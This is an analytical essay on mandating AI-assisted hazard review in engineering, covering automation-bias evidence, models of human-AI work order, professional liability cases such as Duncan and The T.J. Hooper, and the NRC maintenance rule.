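Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same simulated flying task, and adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. However, the co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems during the task, and none of the students had professional training. The result may therefore not apply to a nuclear reviewer with a specific section to check.

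Giving engineers more time to review may not reduce how often they follow wrong advice, but it may make the resulting errors smaller. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, whether or not they were under time pressure. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger.

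In the same experiment, the experts made their own judgments before seeing the AI's advice. That advice then corrected 29 of their errors but caused 38 new ones, so judging first did not make bad advice harmless.

### Who goes first

The order of work is the only feature of the process that a rule could easily specify. Siddique compares four ways for engineers and an AI to share a hazard analysis, and gives a formula for the proportion of hazards that each way finds. In all four, an engineer alone finds 85 percent (h = 0.85) and the AI alone finds 65 percent (a = 0.65).

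| Arrangement | Proportion of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineers review | a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)ᵏ] | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a) | 88% |
| AI does only clerical work | h × (1 − e × d) | 84% |
| Engineer goes first, AI looks for gaps | h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × a | 90% |

When the AI writes the draft, k is the number of engineers reviewing it, here one, and s is the share of an engineer's ability to find hazards that remains after reading it. Siddique multiplies three effects to get an s of 0.168. The draft's framing of the problem hides a fifth of the possible hazards (0.8), checking the draft leaves only 30 percent of the engineer's effort for looking elsewhere (0.3), and engineers doubt themselves, so they keep only 70 percent of the hazards they think of that the AI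 did not list (0.7). The variable t is the share of time left after managers see how quickly the AI works and cut the schedule. A cut from 40 hours to 24, for example, makes t 0.6. An engineer who would have found 85 percent of hazards alone now finds under 9 percent of those the AI missed, which adds three percentage points to the AI's 65 percent.

When engineers and the AI work separately, r × b is the proportion of hazards that everyone misses for the same reason, which is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent, and k is three. In the clerical arrangement, e is the chance that the AI's formatting and filing influence safety judgements, which is 3 percent, and d is the proportion of all hazards that such a mistake would affect, which is half. When the engineer goes first, c is the proportion of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts, which is 70 percent, and v is the loss of fresh thinking because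 the AI has seen the engineer's list, which is 30 percent.

Siddique says that these numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. But the whole ranking depends on them, so it is worth trying other values for a few of them.

The comparison between 68 and 88 percent is uneven because the first figure assumes one engineer and the second assumes three. With three engineers, the AI-first arrangement rises to 73 percent. With one engineer, the separate arrangement falls to 84 percent, which is less than the 85 percent the engineer finds alone. That can't be right, since adding the AI's findings to an engineer's list never shortens it. The formula counts hazards that everyone misses on top of the engineer's usual 15 percent of misses, so a lone engineer in the formula finds only about 78 percent. With three engineers, the AI contributes almost nothing, because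 the formula gives 87.8 percent without it and 87.9 percent with it.

The paper also understates the share of hazards an AI must find for its draft to do no harm. It gives 74 percent, but its own formula, h × (1 − s × t) ÷ (1 − s × t × h), gives 84 percent with the same inputs. At 74 percent, the AI-first arrangement would find 76 percent of hazards, nine points fewer than the engineer alone.

The most important gap is in the engineer-first case, which performs best. Siddique says that managers may cut the time for the engineer's first analysis too, but leaves this out of the formula. If they cut it to 60 percent, as in the AI-first case, the engineer finds 51 percent alone and the combined result drops from 90 to 67 percent, slightly worse than letting the AI draft. A cut of about 8 percent would erase the whole benefit over an engineer with no AI. In this model, a rule that sets the order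 of work but not the time allowed doesn't prevent these losses.

Better AI also changes the ranking. The table keeps Siddique's other assumptions and varies only the proportion of hazards that the AI finds alone.

| AI alone | AI first, one engineer | Engineer first | Separate, three engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 80% | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% | 88% |

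AI-first review finds more hazards than engineer-first review once the AI finds about 91 percent of them. Above that level, rejecting 30 percent of the AI's suggestions loses more hazards than starting from the AI's draft does. The separate arrangement stays at 88 percent because the calculation assumes that everyone misses a fixed 12 percent. That assumption fails if the AI finds 95 percent, since the combined list should then find at least as many. No published test shows a tool finding close to 91 percent of the hazards in an unfamiliar design, but models have improved quickly, and a law that permanently fixed one order could end up requiring the less effective one.

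*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with doctors that comes close to testing these predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own diagnosis. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87 percent.

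Putting 75 and 87 percent into Siddique's formulas gives 88 percent when the AI goes first and 86 percent when the person does. This is the same order as in the trial, though both predictions are a few points too high. Diagnostic scores differ from the share of hazards found, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the trial is the best evidence against a rule that the human must always go first. When the AI is better than the person, holding it back can make the result worse.

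In the trial, the researchers also instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Its list still contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it could see that answer, compared with 3 percent when it could not. An AI system that has read an engineer's hazard analysis may likewise mostly confirm it, including any mistakes.

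### What a rule could ask for

Under the modest rule, an engineer makes a proposal and a tool reviews it, so the process is engineer-first only for the proposal, not for the hazard analysis. The person who redrew the hanger rods was solving a purchasing problem, and would have considered what could go wrong only on reading the tool's findings. To get the benefit Siddique describes, the rule would also have to require the engineer to file a short list of hazards before the tool releases its own. The tool should work from the drawings without seeing the engineer's list. The engineer would then combine the two lists and respond to any differences.

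Having engineers list hazards before they see the AI's output takes time, and it makes sense only where they would otherwise have searched properly. Many small changes get a tick-box form like the one at Williams. If that form finds 20 percent of hazards, Siddique's formulas give 66 percent found when the AI goes first and 45 percent when the engineer does, because the engineer does little searching that the AI's output could reduce. A sensible rule would let the tool go first on minor changes and require the engineer's own list first where a full hazard study is due. Someone might then treat a clean report as proof that no full study is needed, so the decision to skip one should depend on what would happen if the part failed.

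Stein proposes five controls for nuclear reviews. The most demanding is an independent first assessment, which Stein would reserve for findings that significantly affect safety. The evidence is stronger for some of these controls than for others.

| Control | In a design review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified engineer forms a view before seeing the AI's | Deciding first reduces over-reliance in general experiments, but Everett and colleagues found no overall gain from it |
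| Uncertainty and limits | The tool lists the drawings it could not read and the assumptions it made | Students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors, which is only a correlation |
| Traceable evidence | Each finding links to its drawing and code clause | Explanations help when checking is easier than doing the task again |
| Reviews without AI | Staff do some analyses by hand on a fixed schedule | Pilots' skills can fade, but nobody seems to have tested this remedy on engineers |
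| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and the firm plants errors to see who notices | Feeling accountable goes with fewer errors, but imposing it on pilots had no significant effect |

The evidence on deciding first and on explanations comes from *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments. This evidence makes links to sources more promising than prose explanations. An engineer can check in a minute whether a finding cites the right valve, but verifying a fluent paragraph about why a vessel is safe may take as long as doing a fresh analysis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as checking gets harder.

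Mosier and colleagues' finding on accountability is a problem for a mandate. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may be more inclined both to feel responsible and to check. Stein cites a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which a personal sense of accountability reduced both kinds of error, while merely following procedure gave less protection. A law can easily require a signature, but it may have much less influence over whether engineers feel that the judgement is theirs.

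Training has worked somewhat better. In her experiment with crews, Skitka taught some students what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Ordering students to verify every instruction helped little, if at all, and a prompt reading "Verify" beside each one had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from practising with deliberate failures than from warnings that failures can happen, so a firm could remove a serious finding from some reports and use them to train engineers.

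The amount of work the rule requires can make the errors more or less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected its mistakes less often when correcting took extra work. If engineers can accept a finding with one click but must write a page to overrule it, some will accept findings they believe are wrong, and add valves or interlocks that make the plant less safe. Accepting and overruling should take a similar amount of writing.

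A duty to answer findings also requires nothing of engineers where the tool reports nothing, which is where omission errors happen. The rule could require engineers to write two or three sentences on what they checked that the tool did not mention. Firms could then occasionally plant a known fault in a design, as Stein suggests, and see whether engineers find it when the tool doesn't. If the detection rate falls year after year, the review is making engineers check less, and the firm would know this before an accident happened.

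## Who answers for an error

When a design subject to automated review fails, four parties may have to answer for it: the engineer who accepted the design, the engineer's employer, the company that supplied the tool and the regulator that required the review. Each party's responsibility depends on what went wrong. The tool may have missed the hazard, or the engineer may have overruled a correct finding, followed a false one or never run the tool.

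No court appears to have ruled on an automated hazard review. The closest guidance comes from licensing law, old negligence cases, a new European law on defective products and experiments with mock jurors. A licensing board can end an engineer's career and a civil court can order compensation, but the same mistake may lead to one and not the other.

### What the seal commits an engineer to

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm, G.C.E. International, and his seal was on its drawings. Duncan, an employee, ran the project. The board also revoked the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

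The engineers mainly relied on custom, arguing that steel fabricators often designed connections and that they had expected Havens Steel to design these. The court called evidence of custom "simply irrelevant". Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the drawings responsible for the connections, whoever designed them. Under this non-delegable duty, an engineer can hand over the work but still answers for the result. Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for shop drawings by people he had no power to direct. The court rejected this argument because his firm had contracted to provide all the structural engineering and he had sealed its drawings without disclaiming any part of the project.

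An engineer who relies on a reviewing tool could make nearly the same argument as Gillum, since no engineer can direct the company that trained the model. A court that followed *Duncan* would probably reject it too.

The engineers argued that one of their errors, specifying ordinary steel for the rods instead of high-strength steel, had not caused the collapse. The court replied that they had breached their duty, at the latest, when the defective design went into the building with their approval. A board could therefore discipline an engineer for sealing unchecked work even if the structure never failed.

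In *Duncan*, the board had to show gross negligence rather than an honest mistake. The court accepted a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and the more dangerous the structure, the more care the engineer owed. Under that test, an engineer who checks a pressure vessel properly and still misses something is unlikely to lose a licence. The same engineer might owe damages, for which ordinary carelessness is normally enough. According to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, a chapter on Missouri law, people suing designers often cite *Duncan* to argue that an engineer's seal alone creates a duty to compensate them. The case gives that argument little support because the judges stressed that they were not deciding a civil claim.

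Most licensing law also requires professionals to exercise responsible charge, meaning direct control and judgement, over the work they seal. In North Carolina, according to the state transportation department's ethics training material (NCDOT, 2026), they must have authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress as well as at the end. In Missouri, licensees must prepare whatever they seal or personally supervise its preparation (*Mo. Rev. Stat. § 327.411*, 2026).

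The Supreme Court of Missouri has read "prepare" broadly. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), an engineer had taken over an unpaid architect's drawings, added structural calculations, made the changes the city wanted and sealed every page. The board suspended him because he had never supervised the architect. The court reversed the decision because he had reviewed the drawings thoroughly and accepted responsibility for all of them. It said the supervision requirement is for unlicensed subordinates. An AI system has no licence, so its design seems closer to a subordinate's work than to the architect's, and a thorough check at the end may not be enough.

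### What professional bodies say about AI

The National Society of Professional Engineers reached a similar conclusion in an ethics opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, about a hypothetical environmental engineer who uses AI to draft a report and design documents. The engineer checks the report against journal articles but gives the designs only a cursory look, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board approved of how the engineer checked the report but held that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the designs. It said that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's, and that reading a document after someone else has finished it does not amount to responsible charge.

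NSPE's definition of responsible charge hardly affects a rule under which AI reviews an engineer's own proposal, because the engineer has done the design. It is a serious problem when an AI system recommends a design and then reviews it, because an engineer who joins at the end to read both outputs would not have responsible charge, however good the review was.

The board also criticised the engineer for putting the client's data into an open AI system without permission. NSPE's code makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so a mandate might remove the ethical objection without changing the risk of a leak.

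Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reprints a statement that the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) made after a 2024 workshop with 150 licensing board members. *Artificial Intelligence and the Architectural Profession* (2026), from the American Institute of Architects (AIA), encourages members to explore AI while protecting the public. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide to checking machine-assisted work, compares the positions of NCARB, AIA, NSPE and ICOR, the last of which has issued principles for several licensed professions. It concludes that all four leave responsibility with the professional and expect a qualified person to review AI output. None of them has set a binding method for that review.

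NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) would extend responsibility beyond the user. It proposes that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If that became law, someone at the tool's supplier might hold a licence that could be revoked.

### The tool misses the hazard

Suppose a tool compares the Hyatt's approved drawings with the fabricator's and reports no problems, and the structural engineer then approves the two rods. The engineer's legal position would be nearly the same as if there had been no tool. A report with no findings does not replace a load calculation, and under *Duncan* it would be hard to argue that someone else was supposed to do one.

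An employer can also be held responsible for its engineers' errors. G.C.E. lost its certificate because of what Duncan and Gillum did, and employers generally have to pay damages for their employees' negligence. An employer that halved the time for design checks after buying the tool would also have to answer for that decision.

Suppliers' liability is about to change in Europe. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures even if nobody was careless. The directive covers products that first go on sale or into commercial use after 8 December 2026. Tools already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for a time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability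 Directive*, a later update may bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for software whose supplier keeps replacing the underlying model.

EU governments have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and some are running late. Jones Day found that only Hungary had done so by June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

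Several of the directive's provisions are especially relevant to review tools. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court judging whether it is defective must consider any failure to do so. A supplier that advertises a tool for finding hazards would struggle to explain why it missed a well-known one. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the supplier can try to disprove it. The supplier also can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, or pay that person less because the engineer was careless too.

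Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, death, lost personal data or damage to property that isn't used purely for business. If a tool had missed the reboiler valves at a European plant like Williams's, the families of the dead workers might have had a claim, but the company would have had to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the cost of its plant, and that contract may well limit what it can recover. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and free open-source software supplied outside any business. A firm that builds its own reviewing tool counts as the manufacturer. Most claims expire after ten years, but a building can stand much longer with a hidden flaw.

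The main dispute would probably be over causation. An injured person would say that the engineer would have changed the design if the tool had reported the danger. The supplier would say that the engineer had overruled most of the tool's findings that year and would have overruled this one too, and it could use the firm's own records of those responses as evidence.

The directive does not cover claims that an engineer or employer was careless, which are governed by national law. A proposed EU law would have made such claims easier to prove where AI was involved, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). The Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI should count as products in Britain too. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the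 consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow late that year.

Public authorities are usually difficult to sue for approving a bad plan, so the regulator is the least exposed of the four. However, its rules could affect the supplier's liability. Under the directive, a supplier is not liable if the defect results from obeying the law. A rule that only required firms to use some reviewing tool would not give suppliers that defence, but one that listed the exact checks and left out connections might. The injured person could then have no claim against the supplier and would find it very hard to sue the regulator.

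### The engineer overrules a correct warning

A technician at G.C.E. who was checking the fabricator's drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The court found that he had not done the calculations needed to know that. It also found that he had assured an architect that the change was safe, and it upheld a finding of misconduct for that assurance.

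The technician only asked the question aloud. Under a rule requiring recorded responses, the project file would have shown the finding, Duncan's answer and the lack of a calculation. People judging the engineer afterwards would probably treat that file as strong evidence, and experiments on radiologists give some idea of how strong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people that used the brain bleed case and varied when the radiologist read the scan.

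| Experiment | What the mock jurors read | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI involved | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | Nearly 75% |
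| 2026 | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Overruling a correct AI raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 19 percentage points compared with having no AI. In the follow-up, an extra reading before the AI's result lowered that share by about 22 points, to slightly below the 56 percent seen with no AI, although the extra reading did not help the patient. This gives engineers a legal reason to write their own list of hazards before opening the tool's report, even where the evidence that doing so improves the review is mixed.

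A required review would probably put engineers in a similar position if they dismissed a correct warning and someone got hurt. But a hazard tool may return dozens of findings on one design, most of them minor or wrong. In the hypothetical firm whose tool raised 114 warnings, 98 were false. Jurors who heard only about the correct warning would think the engineer careless, but they might not if they also heard about the 98 false ones. In the 2025 experiment, telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient.

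Engineers also have a better way to settle a disagreement than radiologists do, because the load on a hanger rod can be calculated, while two people can read the same scan differently. An engineer who overruled the tool should fare better than the radiologist in these studies if they kept the calculation, and worse if they never did one.

The people who decide real cases may also differ from the mock jurors. The mock jurors read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert evidence and argue with each other. An administrative commission, a licensing board and judges decided *Duncan*, without a jury. Many members of a licensing board are engineers, who might sympathise with a colleague who trusted professional judgement over software.

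*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that accepting AI advice may reduce a doctor's liability for an error. In the study, 248 German doctors took the role of medical expert, on whom German judges rely heavily, in a lawsuit over chemotherapy that had harmed a patient. They rated how reasonable the treatment decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, they gave an average of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. A sample of 1,202 US adults gave 5.45 and 4.74, almost the same gap. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have shifted since.

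How far the employer is to blame depends on who applied the pressure. If a manager saw the finding and pushed for approval, as happened before the Challenger launch, the record should show it. The supplier and the regulator have their strongest defence in this case, because the tool worked and the rule worked as intended until somebody ignored the result.

### The engineer follows a false finding

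Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a vessel's relief valve vents onto a walkway, and recommends a shut-off valve in the vent line. The engineer accepts the finding and adds the valve. Later a worker closes it, the vessel overheats and bursts, and someone dies.

The engineer answers for the new valve as for any other design decision. NSPE's ethics board compared AI to an intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting. Anyone who understood this recommendation would have seen that the valve could cut the vessel off from its pressure relief.

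Legal 500's guide gives a more ordinary example. A language model combines a building code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance rule that does not exist in the local edition. The architect, under deadline, seals the drawings without looking up the rule. Nobody was assigned to trace the citation, and the guide points out that an investigator would care more about the missed check than about whether the firm had a written procedure.

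Following an AI's unusual advice doesn't appear to protect anyone, so an engineer who accepts it seems to run much the same risk as one who refuses it. In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, US adults rated the doctor 5.16 for accepting the advice and 5.03 for rejecting it, effectively no difference. The result matched the earlier US experiment that the study repeated, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

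With ordinary findings, though, the engineer has good reason to accept nearly everything. A finding might call for a $50,000 valve to prevent an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $2 million. The valve prevents only $2,000 of expected harm, so it is a poor purchase. But the client pays for it, while an engineer who overrules the finding faces a claim if the accident happens, and mock jurors would uphold that claim about three times in four. Accepting the finding therefore removes an expected liability of about $1,500 for the engineer. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, sees the same incentive among doctors and says it leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

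The supplier is more exposed to liability here than when its tool produces no finding, because the tool's recommendation led directly to the dangerous change. Under the European directive, a warning to check all output would be considered in deciding whether the tool was defective, but it could not remove the supplier's liability. The employer would have to explain any procedure that made it easier to accept findings than to overrule them.

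The regulator's responsibility is greatest if the rule includes a gate. An engineer who knew the finding was false but could not get approval without adding the valve could fairly blame whoever wrote the rule. A licensing board might reply that the engineer should have refused to seal the drawings, but few engineers can do that without losing the job. This problem is one of the strongest reasons for letting engineers overrule findings.

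### Nobody ran a review

Even without a mandate, an engineer or firm can be at fault for not using an available tool. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic American authority, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not fitting radios.

In March 1928, two tugs each left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York with three coal barges in tow. A gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The government's weather station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after receiving a forecast or seeing others turn in. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were the masters' own, and neither was working. Hardly any towing company supplied radios at the time. The relevant statute required ships to carry a transmitter to call for help but did not mention receivers.

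Judge Learned Hand held that this did not excuse the tugs' owner. He wrote that an entire trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that the courts should decide what care required. The barges were unseaworthy too, and their pumps had failed, so the owner had to pay only half the value of the lost barges.

Supporters of AI review could compare a firm without a reviewing tool to a tug without a radio. The comparison is strongest for narrow jobs, such as checking a fabricator's drawings against the approved ones, where the software is cheap and a person can confirm the result in minutes. But Hand had good evidence on several points that remain doubtful for AI. Radios were inexpensive and reasonably reliable if maintained, while AI hazard lists have contained many invalid entries in published tests. Radios also gave warnings that a master could get in no other way, whereas an engineer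 can find a doubled load by doing the calculation. One of the masters testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, but Duncan's answer to his technician shows that a warning doesn't always change a decision.

A mandate would make the claimant's case easier. American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, and any penalty for the breach would be added to the damages. The claimant would still have to show that the review would have prevented the accident. The obvious defendant would be the employer if it had not bought the tool, or the engineer if they had skipped a tool the employer provided. The supplier would not be responsible, and the regulator would have to explain why its inspectors had missed the breach.

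A firm can also claim to have done a review it never did. While the Hyatt was under construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. The firm later reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, when it had checked only the roof steel. A review tool that keeps its own log would have shown that nobody had loaded the walkway drawings.

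### Insurance

Liability matters less to an individual engineer if an insurer pays. Legal 500's guide reports that insurers are now examining how design firms use AI, and that a firm may have to explain, with evidence, how it checks AI-assisted work. It advises firms to ask their brokers about exclusions that affect AI-assisted services.

Under a mandate, such an exclusion could leave a firm that ran the required review with worse cover than one that broke the law by skipping it. Suppose a policy excludes any claim "arising from the use of AI", an engineer overrules a finding from the required tool, and someone is hurt. The insurer could argue that the claim arises from AI because the disputed decision was a response to the tool. An exclusion limited to designs that AI produced would not have this effect. A legislature should therefore read the policies on offer before it passes a mandate,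 and might need to bar insurers from excluding claims that arise from reviews the law requires.

A mandate could also eventually help with insurance. Insurers price risks from records, and they would learn far more from thousands of review findings, recorded with the responses and outcomes, than from a questionnaire at renewal. For now, good records can support a firm's application, but what the insurer pays depends on the policy's wording.

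### The engineer as a crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

A required review could easily make an engineer answerable for an error that other people's decisions made more likely. The supplier decides how many false alarms the tool raises, the employer decides which tool to buy and how many hours to allow for it, and the regulator requires everyone to use one. If the engineer has one afternoon to answer 40 findings and wrongly dismisses an important one, the engineer's signature is on the dismissal.

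Licensing law deliberately concentrates responsibility on one person. The judges in *Duncan* said Missouri's statute is meant to make a known, identified engineer answerable, and that the engineer accepts this in exchange for the right to practise. That seems fair when the engineer is in control. Duncan could have done the calculation or refused the change, and nobody appears to have stopped him. Elish's worry applies when the engineer has the responsibility without the time, information or authority to exercise it. North Carolina's definition of responsible charge is a reasonable test, since under it an engineer who can't reject work in progress doesn't have responsible charge.

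Supporters of a recorded response can reply that the record protects the engineer. It shows investigators what the tool reported and why the engineer disagreed. Without it, they have to reconstruct events from memory, and the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. Penn State's follow-up gives this some support, because a radiologist attracted much less blame when the account included the reading made before consulting the AI.

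The reply works only if the record covers everyone. A form with a box for the engineer's reasons but none for the manager's deadline shows one person's decision in detail and hides the others. The record should therefore include the tool's version, the documents it read, the number of findings, the hours allowed for answering them, and the name of the person who authorised the work. Software can log most of these, but the hours allowed would have to come from the employer, which has the most reason to leave them out.

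### Should compliance protect the engineer?

A law that requires engineers to use a tool could also protect those who use it properly. The strongest protection would be a safe harbour, under which an engineer who ran the review and answered every finding could not be liable for what the review covered. No such protection seems to exist for engineers now. Legal 500's guide warns that even a firm that follows and documents a careful method gets no safe harbour from it.

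The first argument for protection is fairness. A mandate would oblige engineers to list the warnings they had dismissed, and the juror experiments suggest that a single correct warning on that list could make them considerably more likely to lose in court. If engineers can't safely disagree with the tool, they will accept findings they believe are wrong, and clients will pay for unnecessary valves. Engineers will also write their reasons with a future court in mind, in language too vague to help the next engineer. Protection might also make insurers more willing to cover the work.

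Opponents of a safe harbour argue that the seal lets people who walk under a structure rely on an engineer having judged it safe. A safe harbour would let engineers defend themselves by showing that they had run the software. The harm would be greatest when the tool reports no problems, because the engineer would then have a complete legal defence and very little reason to keep looking. That would add a legal incentive to automation bias. In experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of this kind, although imposing accountability has had little effect.

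A safe harbour would also take compensation away from injured people. In the European Union they might still claim against the supplier, because the directive bars national governments from limiting a supplier's liability to them. Elsewhere they might have nobody to claim from. The safe harbour would fix the standard of care at whatever the rule required when it passed. The Second Circuit did not treat a statute about transmitters as settling whether a tug needed a receiver, and a court in ten years should not treat a statute about this year's reviewing tools as settling what a careful engineer does.

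The arguments support protecting engineers from liability for some errors but not others. There is no good reason to protect an engineer who accepted a clean report without checking, because that would reward the behaviour that makes a mandate risky. There is a much better argument for protecting an engineer who overruled a finding and gave a reason that another engineer could test. A rule could provide that overruling a finding does not by itself prove negligence, and that the jury must also hear how often the tool had been wrong. The injured person could still win by showing that the engineer's reason was bad.

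That rule would not have helped Duncan, because he had no calculation to support his answer to the technician's question about the rods. It would have given some protection to an engineer who added up the loads, made an honest error in the capacity of the beam and filed the working. The next person to open the file would also have had a chance to find the mistake.

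## Safety rules that already require a risk review before work goes ahead

Since 28 November 2000, nuclear power plants in the United States have had to review the risk of maintenance before starting it. Under paragraph (a)(4) of the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, a plant "shall assess and manage the increase in risk" that the work may cause. The paragraph does not mention software, and the reviews do not use AI. But most plants use a computer to estimate the risk of a proposed job, and federal inspectors check that they did so in time. The paragraph is therefore the closest precedent for a required automated risk review.

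### From "should" to "shall"

Maintenance keeps a nuclear plant's equipment reliable but makes the plant less safe while the work lasts, because a pump that has been taken apart can't cool the reactor. In the 1990s, as electricity markets opened to competition, plants began doing more maintenance while the reactor was running, which shortened the next shutdown. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power* (1998) describes plant visits in 1994 that left the agency's senior managers worried that planners and managers did not understand which combinations of equipment were dangerous to remove together. Each plant's licence limited how long an item could be out of service, but the limits assumed one random failure at a time, not the deliberate removal of several items at once.

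The maintenance rule of 1991 advised plants that they "should" take account of all the equipment out of service, but did not require it. NRC inspectors began checking in 1996 and found that all of the first 50 sites had a programme for doing this. But five sites had skipped the assessment before taking particular combinations of equipment out of service, and some of those combinations appear to have been substantially riskier than the plants realised. Another 19 sites had weaknesses, including assessment tools that left out important safety equipment. Talbot, Latta and Correia drew lessons from 68 of these inspections. They were more positive about the rule as a whole and found that plants generally implemented it by following the industry's guideline.

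This is probably the best test so far of leaving such reviews up to the firm. Every site set up a programme when reviews were only advised, but about half of the programmes had weaknesses. These sites were also used to federal inspectors, so a firm like Watson Grinding would probably have done worse. However, NRC doesn't appear to have published a comparable count from after 2000, so the figures show why the agency wanted a mandate but not whether it worked.

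NRC's first draft would have required plants to use the assessment to make sure that they never entered a "risk-significant" combination. Travers, NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments* (1999) that nearly all of the 34 parties who commented were concerned about this wording. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, called the key terms new and subjective. NRC staff replied that the terms were not new, but accepted that the draft could be read as banning every such combination, however small or brief the risk. They dropped the ban and added the word "manage". The final rule therefore lets a plant take a risk if it knows how large the risk is and acts on it.

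### How the software calculates the risk

The software runs a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways the reactor core could be damaged. The model begins with events that could start an accident, such as the loss of outside power. It then traces which equipment would have to fail for the core to overheat, and gives each failure a probability.

Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years on average. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, so the yearly frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000. While one pump is out for repair, cooling depends on the other alone, and the yearly frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

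The plant is in that state only while the repair lasts, so the added risk also depends on time. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the formula:

added risk = (yearly frequency with the equipment out − yearly frequency with everything available) × hours ÷ 8,760

For a 24-hour repair, the result is (0.001 − 0.00001) × 24 ÷ 8,760 (the number of hours in a year), or about 2.7 in a million.

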